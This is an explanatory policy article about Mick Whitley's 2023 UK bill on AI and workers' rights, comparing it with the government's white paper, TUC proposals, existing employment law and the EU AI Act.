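# Mick Whitley's AI and workers' rights bill in the UK debate on AI governance in 2023

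## The 2023 white paper and the dispute over AI at work

Mick Whitley, then the Labour MP for Birkenhead in north-west England, had come to Parliament from the trade union movement. On 17 May 2023 he introduced the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Workers' Rights) Bill, which would have given British workers legal rights over the AI that employers use to hire, monitor and manage them. It was a Ten Minute Rule bill, which a backbench MP introduces in the Commons with a speech of up to ten minutes. Such bills seldom become law, and Whitley's never reached a second reading, the first full debate on a bill's principles.

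Whitley was responding to a white paper on AI that ministers had published seven weeks earlier. A white paper sets out policy before any law is made, and ministers had decided not to legislate for the time being. Unions objected that this left algorithmic management, the use of software to recruit, schedule, monitor, assess or dismiss workers, to laws that Parliament had passed with human managers in mind.

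### What the government proposed

Michelle Donelan, the secretary of state for science, innovation and technology, presented the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) to Parliament on 29 March. It sets out five principles for AI in every sector. Systems should be safe and secure, people should be able to find out how they work, and their results should be fair. Someone should be accountable for each system. The last principle, contestability, means that people harmed by an AI decision should, where appropriate, be able to challenge it.

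The white paper's five principles did not have the force of law. Ministers planned for existing regulators to apply them, including the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission. Each regulator would interpret the principles for its own field and issue guidance. The government expected to introduce a statutory duty on regulators to "have due regard" to the principles later, when parliamentary time allowed, but said it would not do so if the voluntary arrangement worked.

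Ministers argued that early legislation would burden businesses and make it harder to respond as the technology changed. A review by Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, had warned that rushed rules could stifle innovation. Ministers also argued that risk depends on how AI is used, so a chatbot that sorts customer queries for an online clothes shop needs lighter regulation than a similar one used in medical diagnosis. They thought a regulator that knows the field could best judge that difference, and that a new regulator for all AI would only hinder the existing ones. The government still wanted more consistent regulation, because firms complained of a patchwork of overlapping requirements and because it thought people would not adopt a technology they distrusted.

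In the most important sentence for workers, at the end of the passage on contestability, the government states that its approach "will not create new rights or new routes to redress at this stage". A worker with a grievance about software would have the same claims as before, perhaps with clearer guidance. The government also acknowledged that some regulators had told it they lacked the statutory basis to apply the principles. Its own research had found potential gaps in AI expertise and organisational capacity at many regulators, partly because they could not recruit the specialists they wanted.

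### The TUC's rival plan

The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of most British trade unions, had proposed an alternative in its 2021 manifesto, *Dignity at Work and the AI Revolution*. In it, general secretary Frances O'Grady called for new legal rights over AI at work. The plan centred on "high-risk" AI and automated decision-making, in which software makes decisions about a person with little or no human involvement. The TUC wanted to define high risk as broadly as possible without catching harmless uses, and to judge it by the effect on the worker.

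An employer with a high-risk system would have to consult unions about deploying it, describe it in workers' written particulars of employment, and keep a register of such systems open to staff and job applicants. Workers could ask for a personalised explanation of a decision made by software and for a person to review it. They could also insist on dealing with someone face to face about important decisions. They would have a right to disconnect from work communications outside working hours.

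The TUC also wanted to reverse the burden of proof in discrimination claims involving high-risk systems, so that the employer would have to disprove discrimination. Everyone in the chain that led to a system's use would be liable for discrimination unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Workers could go to an employment tribunal if an employer dismissed or mistreated them because of inaccurate data. The TUC explained in *AI must be used to benefit workers* (LabourList, 2021) that the legal proposals drew on recommendations by two employment lawyers, Robin Allen and Dee Masters. That may be why so many of them amend existing employment, equality and data protection law, in a form that an MP could turn into a bill.

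Compared with this list, the white paper offered unions very little. On the day it was published, Paul Nowak, the TUC's general secretary, accused ministers of "passing the buck" to existing regulators, according to the Morning Star's *Unions criticise government's ‘flimsy’ and ‘vague’ artificial Intelligence white paper*. His colleague Kate Bell complained in Computer Weekly's *TUC says government is failing to protect workers from AI harms* (2023) that workers had received vague commitments instead of the enforceable protections they needed, and that regulators lacked the resources to do their jobs. In a statement that April, the TUC called the white paper a "dismal failure".

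The worry about regulators had support well outside the unions. On 21 April the Commons Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee, on which Conservatives held six of the eleven seats, published its findings on the labour market in *Post-pandemic economic growth* (2023). The MPs welcomed the white paper but told the government to assess whether regulators had the expertise and capacity for the work it was giving them. They also wanted businesses to be required to assess the impact of new workplace technology, which they thought employers too often brought in without involving staff.

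### The debate of 26 April

Five days later Whitley opened a debate on AI and the labour market in Westminster Hall, where MPs hold debates without voting. His first few paragraphs were unusually stiff, and he then admitted that ChatGPT had written them. According to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence and the Labour Market* (2023), he spent the rest of his speech arguing for the TUC's manifesto, and he had brought copies for the other MPs.

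Whitley complained that ministers did not intend to put the white paper's principles into statute and were leaving them to "underfunded and overstretched regulators", among which he named the ICO and the Equality and Human Rights Commission. His first complaint leaves out the duty on regulators that the government expected to introduce later, but a worker could not have used that duty against an employer. Devereux Chambers' *Employment law and autonomous decision making* identified the same weakness. It noted that workers generally enforce their rights by claiming compensation in an employment tribunal, and that employers might respect guidance less if it lacked statutory force. The government had itself conceded much of Whitley's point about regulators' capacity, though it had not said that the two bodies he named were short of money.

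Whitley wanted the law to require employers to consult unions before adopting AI. He reminded the minister that Grant Shapps, when business secretary the previous December, had shown interest in the idea and offered to meet Whitley about it. He also announced in his speech that he would introduce a bill on 17 May that built on the TUC's work.

Justin Madders, Labour's shadow minister for employment rights, complained that the white paper ran to 91 pages but mentioned workplaces just three times, never in connection with possible harm. The word "workplace" does occur three times, once in Donelan's foreword, on freeing people from monotonous tasks, once in a line about "improving the workplace", and once on workplace safety. His page count is about right, since the numbered pages stop at 85 and the covers and contents account for the rest.

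The count overstates the omission, though. Under its fairness principle, the white paper lists recruitment among the decisions that AI can seriously affect. It also gives the example of a fictional firm, Good AI Recruitment Limited, whose software shortlists candidates and may discriminate against groups that employers have seldom hired in the past. Its remedy is joint guidance from the equality, data protection and employment agency regulators on how to detect bias and how applicants might contest a result. The white paper has nothing comparable on the monitoring, scheduling, discipline or dismissal of existing staff, which took up most of Madders's speech. He cited a study in which workers described having to spend 95% of the working day on tasks that the system could measure, so that a conversation or a trip to the toilet might count against them.

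### Jobs lost or jobs exposed

Both Labour speakers cited the same forecast but described it differently. Whitley said that 7% of UK jobs could be "automated away" within five years and that as many as 30% could disappear within 20. According to Parallel Parliament's transcript, Madders said that 7% of jobs "could be affected" in five years and 18% in ten, with up to 30% facing possible automation over 20 years.

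The numbers come from *The potential impact of AI on UK employment and the demand for skills*, research that the business department commissioned and published in August 2021. The Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee had just summarised the results: within five years, about 7% of jobs might have a greater than 70% chance of being automated, and that share would grow to 18% after ten years and almost 30% after twenty. These figures estimate exposure to automation. They don't predict job losses or set an upper limit on them, because some jobs above the 70% threshold will survive and some below it will disappear. Madders's wording was closer to the research than Whitley's.

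The same research found that AI would also create many jobs by raising productivity and economic growth. Whitley said AI promised new jobs in health, education, science and technology, but he gave no number. Kevin Hollinrake, the business minister who replied for the government, quoted a World Economic Forum estimate that automation and AI would displace 85 million jobs worldwide by 2025 and create 97 million. A global total does not address Whitley's fear for places like Birkenhead. The town was still living with the losses of the 1980s and 1990s, which new jobs elsewhere had not made up for.

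### The minister's reply

Hollinrake gave the government's best answer to the bill three weeks before Whitley introduced it, in a speech that Parallel Parliament prints in full. He began by saying that Labour's instinct was to regulate as much as possible, while Conservatives credited free markets with much of the past century's progress against poverty and child mortality. The government's "natural inclination" was to support innovation and mitigate any damage. He wanted Britain to stay third in the world for AI investment. He thought a pause in AI development, which Elon Musk and others had just called for, was unwise because China and Russia might not observe it. For workers who lost their jobs, he pointed to free courses and digital skills bootcamps.

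He also said that growth could not come at the expense of workers' rights, and argued that equality law, data protection law and unfair dismissal law already protected those rights. He trusted good employers to use human judgement anyway, and thought a strong jobs market would also protect workers because employers had to compete for staff. Only the legal part of his argument can be tested, and it holds up better for some decisions than for others.

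Hollinrake's strongest argument rested on the Equality Act 2010. The Act bars employers from discriminating against job applicants, or employees with any length of service, because of characteristics such as sex, race, age or disability, and he was right that this covers action based on an algorithm's output. It also prohibits indirect discrimination, where a rule that applies to everyone puts one group at a particular disadvantage and the employer cannot justify it. This could easily include the use of shortlisting software that has learned from past hiring to mark down women.

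Proving such a claim is harder. Under section 136 of the Equality Act 2010, the claimant must first prove facts from which the tribunal could conclude, in the absence of any other explanation, that discrimination took place. Only then does the burden pass to the employer, who must prove that it did not. A rejected applicant may not know the criteria, how other people scored, or perhaps even that software was involved. Many such claims would therefore fail at the first stage for lack of evidence, even if the software had discriminated. The TUC's proposed reversal would have placed the burden on the employer from the start, because the employer has access to the system or can demand answers from its supplier. Employers would then have had to account for their software even when the claim against them was weak.

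Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the version of the EU's data protection regulation that Britain kept after Brexit, dealt directly with automated decisions. It gave people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision had legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right did not apply if the decision was necessary for a contract with the person, domestic law authorised it, or the person had explicitly consented. An employer who relied on the contract or consent exception still had to let the worker obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

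Article 22 applied only to decisions that were "solely" automated. As Devereux Chambers' barristers explained, the ICO treated a factory worker's pay as solely automated if it followed automatically from monitored productivity. If a manager weighed up the software's output before acting on it, Article 22 no longer applied, but a token check was not enough. The barristers pointed to a recent Amsterdam case under the equivalent EU rule, in which Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. The company said that its risk team had taken part in the decisions, but the court found too little evidence that the team's involvement was more than token. Consent was also a doubtful ground for employers to rely on, since few workers can freely refuse the person who pays them. Even on a generous reading, Article 22 did not protect a worker whose manager had properly considered a bad score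 and followed it. The TUC's proposed right to human review would have covered any high-risk decision at work.

Meanwhile, the government was proposing to loosen Article 22. Hollinrake explained that its Data Protection and Digital Information Bill would replace the general prohibition on solely automated decisions with a right to specific safeguards. People would still learn of significant automated decisions about them and could seek human review. Silicon UK's *TUC Warns Workers Left Exposed To AI-Made Decisions* reported that the TUC saw this as a weakening of protection and feared that another clause would reduce the say staff had through impact assessments. Both descriptions were accurate, since the safeguards would remain but solely automated decisions would be generally permitted instead of generally banned. Madders doubted that the safeguards would work in practice. He asked how workers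 would know that a fully automated decision had been made if nobody told them, and whether employers would write a general consent into the contract.

The last protection Hollinrake cited was the Employment Rights Act 1996, under which an employee with two years' continuous service can generally claim for unfair dismissal. The employer must show a fair reason and must have acted reasonably in dismissing for it. An employer who sacked someone on a software score, without checking the data or hearing the employee's account, would have trouble meeting these requirements. Hollinrake added that the protection would cover dismissals in which the algorithmic process had breached the employee's privacy or data protection rights. But it applied only to dismissal, and gave no claim to job applicants, to the many gig workers who are not legally employees, or to anyone whose complaint was about a shift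 pattern, target or pay rate set by software.

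## What Whitley's bill proposed and how it was received

Whitley set out his bill on 17 May, three weeks after the Westminster Hall debate. His speech, printed in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Workers' Rights)* (2023), based the bill on three principles: everyone should be free from discrimination at work, workers should have a say in the big decisions that affect them, and people should be able to understand how their employer uses their data. He said he was not opposed to AI. He kept the bill narrow because he did not believe Parliament could yet deal with every use and misuse of AI, and he left out universal basic income and lifelong training even though he thought the country would need both.

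To show the need for a law, Whitley cited government figures from January 2022, when 68% of large companies and 15% of all businesses used some kind of AI. These figures are little evidence of algorithmic management, because the main uses were things like spam filters, chatbots and voice assistants, according to the law firm Wrigleys' *House of Commons Library publishes paper on AI and employment law* (2023). His examples from recruitment were more relevant. Amazon had scrapped a CV-sifting tool that had learned from a mostly male record of past hires to downgrade applications from women. The TUC had also reported a case in which disabled applicants felt that an AI had marked them down for their voices and facial expressions.

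Under the Ten Minute Rule, another MP may speak against the bill and force a vote. Nobody did, so the Commons gave Whitley leave to introduce it without a vote. He presented the bill with eleven other Labour MPs, including the former shadow chancellor John McDonnell, and the second reading was scheduled for 24 November. The government conceded nothing by staying silent, as it could still block the bill later. Whitley admitted he was "realistic about its chances of becoming law" and hoped at least to start a conversation.

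He also apologised for not having printed the bill in time and promised that MPs would have it shortly. The text seems never to have appeared. In Computer Weekly's *Worker-focused AI Bill introduced by backbench MP Mick Whitley*, Mary Towers, a policy officer at the TUC, described the bill as still being drafted. The bill's official page, UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Workers' Rights) Bill* (2023), gives a long title and a list of stages but no version of the bill. The page for a later AI bill by the Conservative peer Lord Holmes, UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2023), does list a version.

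The only first-hand accounts of the provisions are the speech and Whitley's article in that day's Morning Star, *Workers need protection from expanding artificial intelligence*. Other people's summaries sometimes changed the meaning. Whitley wanted the law to state that "discriminatory data processing is always unlawful". *What consequences might Artificial Intelligence have for employment law?*, a note for clients by the law firm Chattertons, turned this into a ban on processing "discriminatory data", which might prohibit an employer from examining biased hiring records in order to correct them.

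### What the bill would have changed

Like the TUC, Whitley wanted stricter rules for high-risk AI. He left it to the secretary of state to define "high-risk" in guidance for each sector, published "with full input from trade unions and civil society". Guidance can treat a warehouse differently from a hospital, and a minister can revise it faster than Parliament can amend an Act. But the rights to human review and human contact applied only to high-risk decisions, so a minister who disliked those rights could have limited them by keeping the definition narrow. Whitley did not mention employers among the people to be consulted, and they could fairly have complained about that.

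The bill would have required employers to consult employees and their unions "meaningfully" before introducing AI in the workplace. Existing law required consultation on collective redundancies and on the safety effects of new technology, but imposed no general duty to consult before managing people by software. Whitley's duty was broader than the TUC's, which covered only high-risk systems, and taken literally would have applied even to a spam filter. He did not say what would happen to employers who failed to consult, and those who consulted could still have gone ahead over the workforce's objections.

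He proposed to amend the Data Protection Act 2018 to include the statement about discriminatory processing. Data protection law already required processing to be lawful, so an employer whose data processing broke the Equality Act was arguably breaking data protection law too. The amendment would have settled the point. The word "always" might also have removed employers' ability to defend indirect discrimination as a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. That would have been among the most far-reaching changes in the bill, but the speech is too brief to tell whether the amendment would have gone that far.

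The bill would have amended the Employment Rights Act 1996 to let workers go to an employment tribunal if they suffered detrimental treatment because of inaccurate data. Workers could already ask an employer to correct such data, and complain to the ICO or go to the ordinary courts if the employer refused. Under the bill, a warehouse worker could have brought a tribunal claim if, for example, she lost shifts because a scanner had logged her breaks wrongly. She would not have had to be dismissed first, as she would for an unfair dismissal claim.

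Accurate data can also produce unfair results. Towers told Computer Weekly that software might mark a driver down for a sharp turn or high revs that the terrain made necessary. The sensors would have recorded the turn correctly, so the driver could not have claimed that the data was inaccurate. Towers acknowledged that it would not have been discrimination either. The driver would have had to rely on a human review, if the score led to a decision serious enough to count as high-risk.

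Whitley also wanted to add an equality audit to every data protection impact assessment, in which an organisation works out the risks of handling personal data in a particular way. Employers would have had to publish the assessments. The government's data protection bill, by contrast, would have removed the requirement to carry them out, though organisations would still have had to identify and manage risks, according to *Employment Bills*, a guide for employers from the consultancy HR Solutions.

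Of the measures in Whitley's speech, publication came closest to delivering the third principle, that workers should understand how employers use their data. He did not mention the register of high-risk systems or the personalised explanations of decisions that the TUC had asked for. He said he was describing only some of the bill's "key provisions", so he may have meant to include both.

He promised that workers could ask for a person to review any high-risk decision that AI had made, and called this right "universal and comprehensive". They could also insist on dealing with a person while the decision was still pending. He mentioned none of the exceptions in Article 22, but he did not explain when a decision counts as "made by AI". Sian McKinley, an employed barrister at the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills, told MPs and peers that July that in most of the cases her firm saw, software had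 gathered the evidence and a person had then taken the decision (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human rights at work*, 2023). If the bill had left those decisions out, it would have repeated the main fault of Article 22.

The last provisions concerned private life. Workers would have gained a right to disconnect, which Whitley noted Labour's front bench also supported. This right had the weakest connection with AI, since a late-night message from a human manager is just as intrusive. The government would also have had to publish statutory guidance on how data protection law and Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life, apply at work.

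### A rejected applicant

A case like Amazon's illustrates the effect of reversing the burden of proof. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the employer uses a CV filter trained on past hires, most of them men. The filter passes 40 of the men and 20 of the women to a recruiter. One of the 80 rejected women suspects discrimination. The pass rates would support her, but only the employer can see them, and she has only a rejection email.

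The Equality Act required her to produce some evidence first, though McKinley told the committee that she would not need much. If a man got through and a woman who seemed equally qualified from her CV did not, the burden would shift to the employer to prove that sex played no part. An employer who had bought the filter from a supplier and could not explain its results would be "on the hook". McKinley added that, under European case law from outside technology, a lack of transparency might be enough on its own to shift the burden.

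Existing law helps the applicant more than it first appears to, but she still needs some initial evidence. She is unlikely to have the successful man's CV, and may not know there was a filter to ask about.

Under Whitley's bill, she would have skipped the first stage, and the employer would have had to disprove discrimination, presumably with the pass rates, the training data and the supplier's account of how the filter worked. If the filter passed 40 men and 20 women, the employer would have needed a good explanation, such as a real difference in qualifications. If it passed 30 of each, the employer would have had a better chance, but would still have had to pay to prove its case against someone with no evidence.

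The change would have made little difference to a woman who already had the man's CV. It also would not have helped a woman who never suspected that software had rejected her, because she would not have brought a claim. The published equality audit could have helped her more, if it told applicants that the employer used a filter and how women fared under it.

### The press and the unions

The IT trade magazine Computer Weekly ran the fullest report, which went through the provisions, explained that MPs often use Ten Minute Rule bills to test opinion in Parliament, and interviewed Towers at length. The technology news site Digit published a shorter piece, Greenberg's *Workplace AI Regulation Bill Introduced to Parliament*, which judged the bill more specific than the white paper was about making AI fair. The payroll professionals' institute, CIPP (2023), told its members about the bill the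 next day and highlighted the right to disconnect. It said workers could opt out of monitoring as well as messages outside working hours, a detail that Whitley's speech did not go into.

Whitley made his case more combatively in the Morning Star than in the Commons. He repeated his complaint about under-resourced regulators and said the government's approach would "undermine the few rights" that workers already had. The white paper took no rights away, so his charge better fits the government's data protection bill, which would have loosened the rules on automated decisions. He also contrasted Britain with the EU and California, which were preparing laws.

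Apart from the Morning Star, no national newspaper appears to have covered the bill. Editors knew about the subject, since The Guardian's *Calls for stricter UK oversight of workplace AI* (2023) had reported a month earlier on campaigners', unions' and MPs' worries about surveillance and "management by algorithm". They probably found little to report in a backbench bill with no printed text and almost no chance of becoming law.

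Most of the bill's provisions had come from the TUC, and Towers told Computer Weekly that the TUC was "100% supportive" of Whitley's principles. However, she wanted much more consultation than he had proposed. The duty to consult in his bill applied before an employer introduced AI, but unions affiliated to the TUC had found that employers often brought in a system for one purpose and later used its other capabilities. Towers therefore wanted consultation to be a "continuous process", with a right to a trial or review once a system went beyond its original purpose.

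She also wanted workers involved while developers were still designing the technology, and suggested employer-funded technology committees. She pointed out that German works councils can call on a technical expert at the employer's expense. Without such an expert, a union might be consulted about a system that none of its people could assess. She wanted workers to have equal rights over the data collected about them, so that unions could build their own tools to look for discrimination or pay gaps.

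Towers said that consultation had to include "the right to say no". This would be a much bigger change than anything in Whitley's speech. A duty to consult makes an employer listen and give reasons, whereas a right to refuse would give the workforce a veto over how the business is run. Employers who could accept a duty to consult might well oppose a veto. Towers also said that the TUC's proposals were not "the endgame", and described them as pragmatic steps that the government could take quickly.

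There was some wider support for regulation. Chattertons cited a survey of more than 1,000 people by the union Prospect, in which 58% wanted the government to regulate generative AI at work and 12% opposed interference because they thought the technology's benefits were likely to outweigh its downsides. Those who favoured regulation did not necessarily support this bill or its reversed burden of proof.

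### What lawyers told employers

Law firms mostly treated the bill as news for clients. Chattertons thought it unlikely to become law but a useful clue to where employment law might go, and expected Labour to put the right to disconnect in its manifesto. The firm Fiona Bruce listed the main provisions and advised businesses to keep up with developments. Neither firm examined whether the provisions would work, which would have been hard without a text. HR Solutions gave the bill two neutral sentences in its guide.

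In August, the law firm DAC Beachcroft published a list of private members' bills affecting employers, Bell and Chronias's *Progress on Private Members' Bills* (2023), which left out Whitley's bill. The list covered three bills, on sexual harassment, predictable working patterns and flexible working, and the flexible working bill had just become law. Backbenchers could evidently still change employment law in that session, but those three bills had the government's support.

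The House of Commons Library, which provides MPs with impartial research, published a briefing on AI and employment law on 11 August. The briefing may have discussed Whitley's bill, but the summaries for employers by Wrigleys, Wiggin (2023), Global Workplace Insider (*Artificial intelligence and employment law*, 2023, on Norton Rose Fulbright's blog) and Nash (*AI in employment*, in the magazine Personnel Today) do not mention it. Future of Work Hub's *Artificial intelligence and employment law* highlighted two rival proposals from the briefing, an Accountability for Algorithms Act, which a cross-party group of MPs and peers had called for in 2021, and the legal reforms that the TUC had commissioned.

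### The evidence of 5 July

Three witnesses commented on the law in more depth before the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers. They were McKinley; Jeremias Adams-Prassl, a law professor at Oxford; and Anna Thomas, director of the Institute for the Future of Work, a research institute. They discussed many of the issues Whitley's bill covered, but none of them mentioned the bill, so their evidence cannot count as support for it.

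Adams-Prassl argued that data protection law was too general, because the same rules had to serve consumer finance, healthcare and work. He wanted rules specific to employment, which would help employers as well as workers. He described an American case in which a company was accused of using dismissals to target trade unionists. The company argued that the local manager neither understood nor controlled the productivity system that had dismissed them. Employment law assumes that a manager makes the decision and can answer for it. The rights to human review and human contact in Whitley's bill would have put a person back into the process, though perhaps only after the decision had been made.

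Adams-Prassl would have gone further than Whitley, whose speech contained no bans, and prohibited some uses, such as predicting which workers might become pregnant or join a union. He also worried about facial recognition, which works worse on faces that are not white and male. A ride-hailing app that fails to recognise a driver may accuse him of fraud and cut off his access. Courts would usually treat this as indirect discrimination, which a company could try to justify on grounds of public safety. Adams-Prassl thought some of these cases should count as direct discrimination, so that companies could not justify them.

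Thomas pointed to harms that the Equality Act may not cover. Software can sort people by postcode or voice, or by a combination of traits that matches no characteristic the Act protects. Reversing the burden of proof would not help someone whose treatment was unfair but not legally discriminatory. Because these systems make predictions about groups, she did not think it was enough for individuals to sue afterwards. She wanted employers to assess the effects on workers beforehand and keep monitoring those effects. Whitley's audits would have met part of this demand, but they covered only equality.

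McKinley raised the more basic problem that people are reluctant to sue their current employer. This weakens any right a worker must enforce alone, including the tribunal claim over inaccurate data. Consultation and published audits do not depend on one person's willingness to go to court, so they may have been the more valuable part of the bill for staff already in a job.

The witnesses also showed why guidance on Article 8 might have been useful. In *Bărbulescu v Romania*, a case about an employee's private messages, the European Court of Human Rights had decided that employers who monitor staff must tell them, have a legitimate reason, and keep the intrusion in proportion to that reason. Adams-Prassl said employers struggled to apply these criteria. The ICO had withdrawn its old employment practices code and was still preparing more specific guidance.

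### The case for employers

No employers' organisation seems to have responded publicly to the bill. Industry had generally welcomed the white paper, according to Computer Weekly, and businesses had little reason to campaign against a bill that was likely to fail. The best arguments on their side are in the committee's evidence.

McKinley preferred the word "monitoring" to "surveillance" and gave good reasons for employers to monitor workers. Employers scan emails to stop confidential information from leaking, record drivers' hours to keep them safe and within the law, and send help if someone working alone has not moved for a long time. Lord Henley suggested that an employer who failed to monitor a remote worker in an unsafe place might be neglecting a duty of care. A requirement to consult before introducing any AI could delay some of this monitoring, unless Parliament made exceptions.

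Smaller firms had a further difficulty because they buy their software and, as Adams-Prassl told the committee, are at the mercy of the vendors. Algorithmic management also comes built into everyday products such as Microsoft Teams, so an employer might introduce it without meaning to. Whitley would have made such a firm prove that a supplier's product had not discriminated, but in his speech he proposed no duty on the supplier to help. McKinley wanted to require developers to disclose what they had trained their systems on and how the systems reached decisions, which would have made the reversed burden of proof much fairer.

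Baroness Kennedy, a Labour peer, asked the witnesses whether heavier regulation would hold back productivity. Thomas said no, but conceded that there was no research on causation. She cited a survey with Warwick Business School in which 79% of firms were using automation technologies, including AI. Firms that informed and consulted their staff tended to get better results from the technologies. Well-run firms may be more likely both to consult staff and to get good results, so the survey does not show that a legal duty to consult would raise productivity, though it does make it harder to assume that consultation holds productivity back.

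McKinley, whose practice included work for employers, also wanted legally binding rules on AI. She said that companies struggled to know what the law required, especially if they operated in several countries, and that careful employers needed protection from being undercut by less careful ones.

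## The EU AI Act, the Bletchley summit and the end of the bill

By then the EU was negotiating binding rules of the kind McKinley wanted. Whitley had pointed to them in the Morning Star as a contrast to British policy, though in May 2023 the EU AI Act was still a draft. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, had published the draft in April 2021, and the Act did not become law until 2024.

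### What the Act requires of employers

The Act works much like product safety law. It bans a few uses of AI. It puts most of the duties for uses it classes as high-risk on the "provider" that develops the system, and lighter ones on the "deployer" that uses it, such as an employer. The full text, in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), lists software for targeting job adverts, filtering applications and evaluating candidates as high-risk. It also lists software for deciding on terms of work, promotion or dismissal, for allocating tasks according to people's behaviour or traits, and for monitoring and evaluating performance.

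That covers nearly everything the TUC meant by algorithmic management. The examples in the European Commission's *Employment* guidance include a scheduler that gives better shifts to workers with better ratings, and software that suspends tutors from an online platform if they score below four out of five for three weeks running. The tutors are self-employed, so many British employment rights would not protect them. A tool for booking desks is not high-risk, nor is one that tracks parcels to catch delivery errors.

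Providers can exempt a listed system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it only schedules interviews. They make this judgement themselves but must document it. They can't exempt software that profiles people, and since profiling includes using personal data to assess someone's performance or behaviour, this rules out an exemption for most software that scores workers.

The Commission's draft guidelines make clear that leaving the final decision to a manager does not exempt a system either, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*. On this point the Act is broader than Article 22 of the UK GDPR.

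The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out what deployers must do. An employer must follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people with the authority to oversee the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. If the employer has reason to think there is a serious risk, it must stop using the system and alert the authorities. It must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. Under a separate article, they can ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them.

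The Act bans AI that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. It defines emotion recognition as relying on biometric data, such as a face or voice, so the ban doesn't cover software that guesses a worker's mood from the wording of emails. The Commission's guidelines limit "safety" to protecting life and health, so the exception doesn't extend to watching for signs of theft or fraud. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *AI at Work* (2025) welcomed that reading but objected that the guidelines also added exceptions missing from the Act.

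The system in Whitley's example of the disabled job applicants would probably fall under the ban if it inferred emotions from their voices and faces. If it scored their suitability in some other way, it would be high-risk but legal.

### Consulting workers or informing them

Four weeks after Whitley introduced his bill, the European Parliament adopted its position on the Act by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The amendments, which EUR-Lex prints beside the Commission's draft, included duties on employers to consult workers' representatives "with a view to reaching an agreement" before using a high-risk system, and to tell the employees affected.

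The ETUC, the European confederation of trade unions, welcomed the duty and complained that the Commission's draft had contained no rules on using AI at work. That was an exaggeration, because the draft already required users of high-risk systems to follow the instructions, monitor the systems and keep logs. But those duties were general, and the draft gave workers no say.

The duty to consult was dropped in negotiations with national governments. Under the final Act, employers need only inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system. *Recital 92*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says that this leaves existing duties to consult unchanged. A 2002 EU directive already required larger employers to consult on decisions likely to change the organisation of work substantially, which could include introducing algorithmic management. The new duty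 to inform matters most where the directive does not apply, particularly in small firms. Britain still had regulations based on the directive, but in most cases an employer had to act only if enough employees asked.

Whitley's proposed duty to consult went further than the final Act, since he wanted employers to consult "meaningfully" before introducing any AI. The European Parliament's version covered only high-risk systems, but it would have required employers to try to reach an agreement, which is arguably more demanding than meaningful consultation. Neither proposal gave workers the right to refuse that Towers wanted.

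### Human review and discrimination

Whitley's bill offered individual workers more on human review than the EU AI Act does. The Act makes employers oversee high-risk systems and explain certain decisions, but does not entitle a worker to have a person reconsider one. EU workers still have the GDPR's right to human intervention, but it applies only to solely automated decisions. However, the Act's duty of oversight applies before anyone complains. It also covers software that only assists a manager, which Whitley's right to review might not have covered.

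The bill and the Act differed more on discrimination. Whitley's bill would have reversed the burden of proof, which the Act does not change. EU equality law already has a two-stage test like Britain's, so the bill would have helped a rejected applicant more in court.

The EU Act tries to prevent discrimination at an earlier stage. Providers of high-risk systems must look for bias and correct it, and must document how accurate their systems are for particular groups of people. The provider of a CV filter trained mostly on men's CVs would therefore have to address the bias before selling the filter. This would also help small firms that depend on their vendors.

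The published equality audits Whitley proposed were more ambitious than anything the Act requires of most employers. The European Parliament had wanted most users of high-risk AI to assess its effects on fundamental rights, and not to use it if they could not find a way to limit the harm. The final Act confines that assessment mainly to public bodies, private providers of public services, and certain lenders and insurers, so an ordinary private employer does not have to do one.

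Whitley's bill would have let workers bring claims to an employment tribunal, while the EU AI Act relies mainly on national authorities that can investigate and fine companies. A worker who is afraid to sue may do better under the Act if the authority is active. Someone who wants compensation gets little from the Act and must use other laws.

Whitley's bill was therefore stronger on consultation, individual review and the burden of proof, while the Act did more to control suppliers and banned a practice outright. An EU country could have both, because the Act allows member states to keep or introduce laws that protect workers better. European unions still want more from the EU itself. IndustriAll Europe, a federation of manufacturing unions, reported that Isabelle Schömann, the ETUC's deputy general secretary, had called the Act an important first step that had done little about the rapid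 rollout of AI in workplaces.

### The postponement

Most of these workplace rules do not apply yet. Employers' duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, moved them to 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices will apply from 2 August 2028. EU legislators said that the technical standards that providers need to show compliance were late, and that member states had been slow to set up the bodies that would check compliance. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

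Even after December 2027, the high-risk rules will not apply to systems already on the market by then, such as a CV filter used by a private employer, until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

The Omnibus kept the ban on emotion recognition at work. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce it since that August. About a year after it took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any action under the Act's bans. Whitley was right that the EU was legislating while Britain waited, but more than three years after his speech, the Act had given EU warehouse workers few rights they could use.

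### The autumn of 2023

The next call for legislation in Britain came from the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, a cross-party group of MPs chaired by the Conservative Greg Clark. Its interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence*, published on 31 August 2023, identified twelve challenges for policymakers, including employment, bias, privacy and the difficulty of explaining what AI systems do. The MPs thought the white paper's approach was already in danger of falling behind the technology, and urged ministers to put a narrowly focused AI bill in the next King's Speech, the government's list of planned laws.

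A general election was due by January 2025, so the coming session of Parliament would probably be the last before it. The MPs worried that if ministers did not legislate in that session, the EU and the United States might set the rules that everyone else followed. The MPs' main example of what the bill might contain was the duty on regulators to have regard to the white paper's principles, not new rights for workers.

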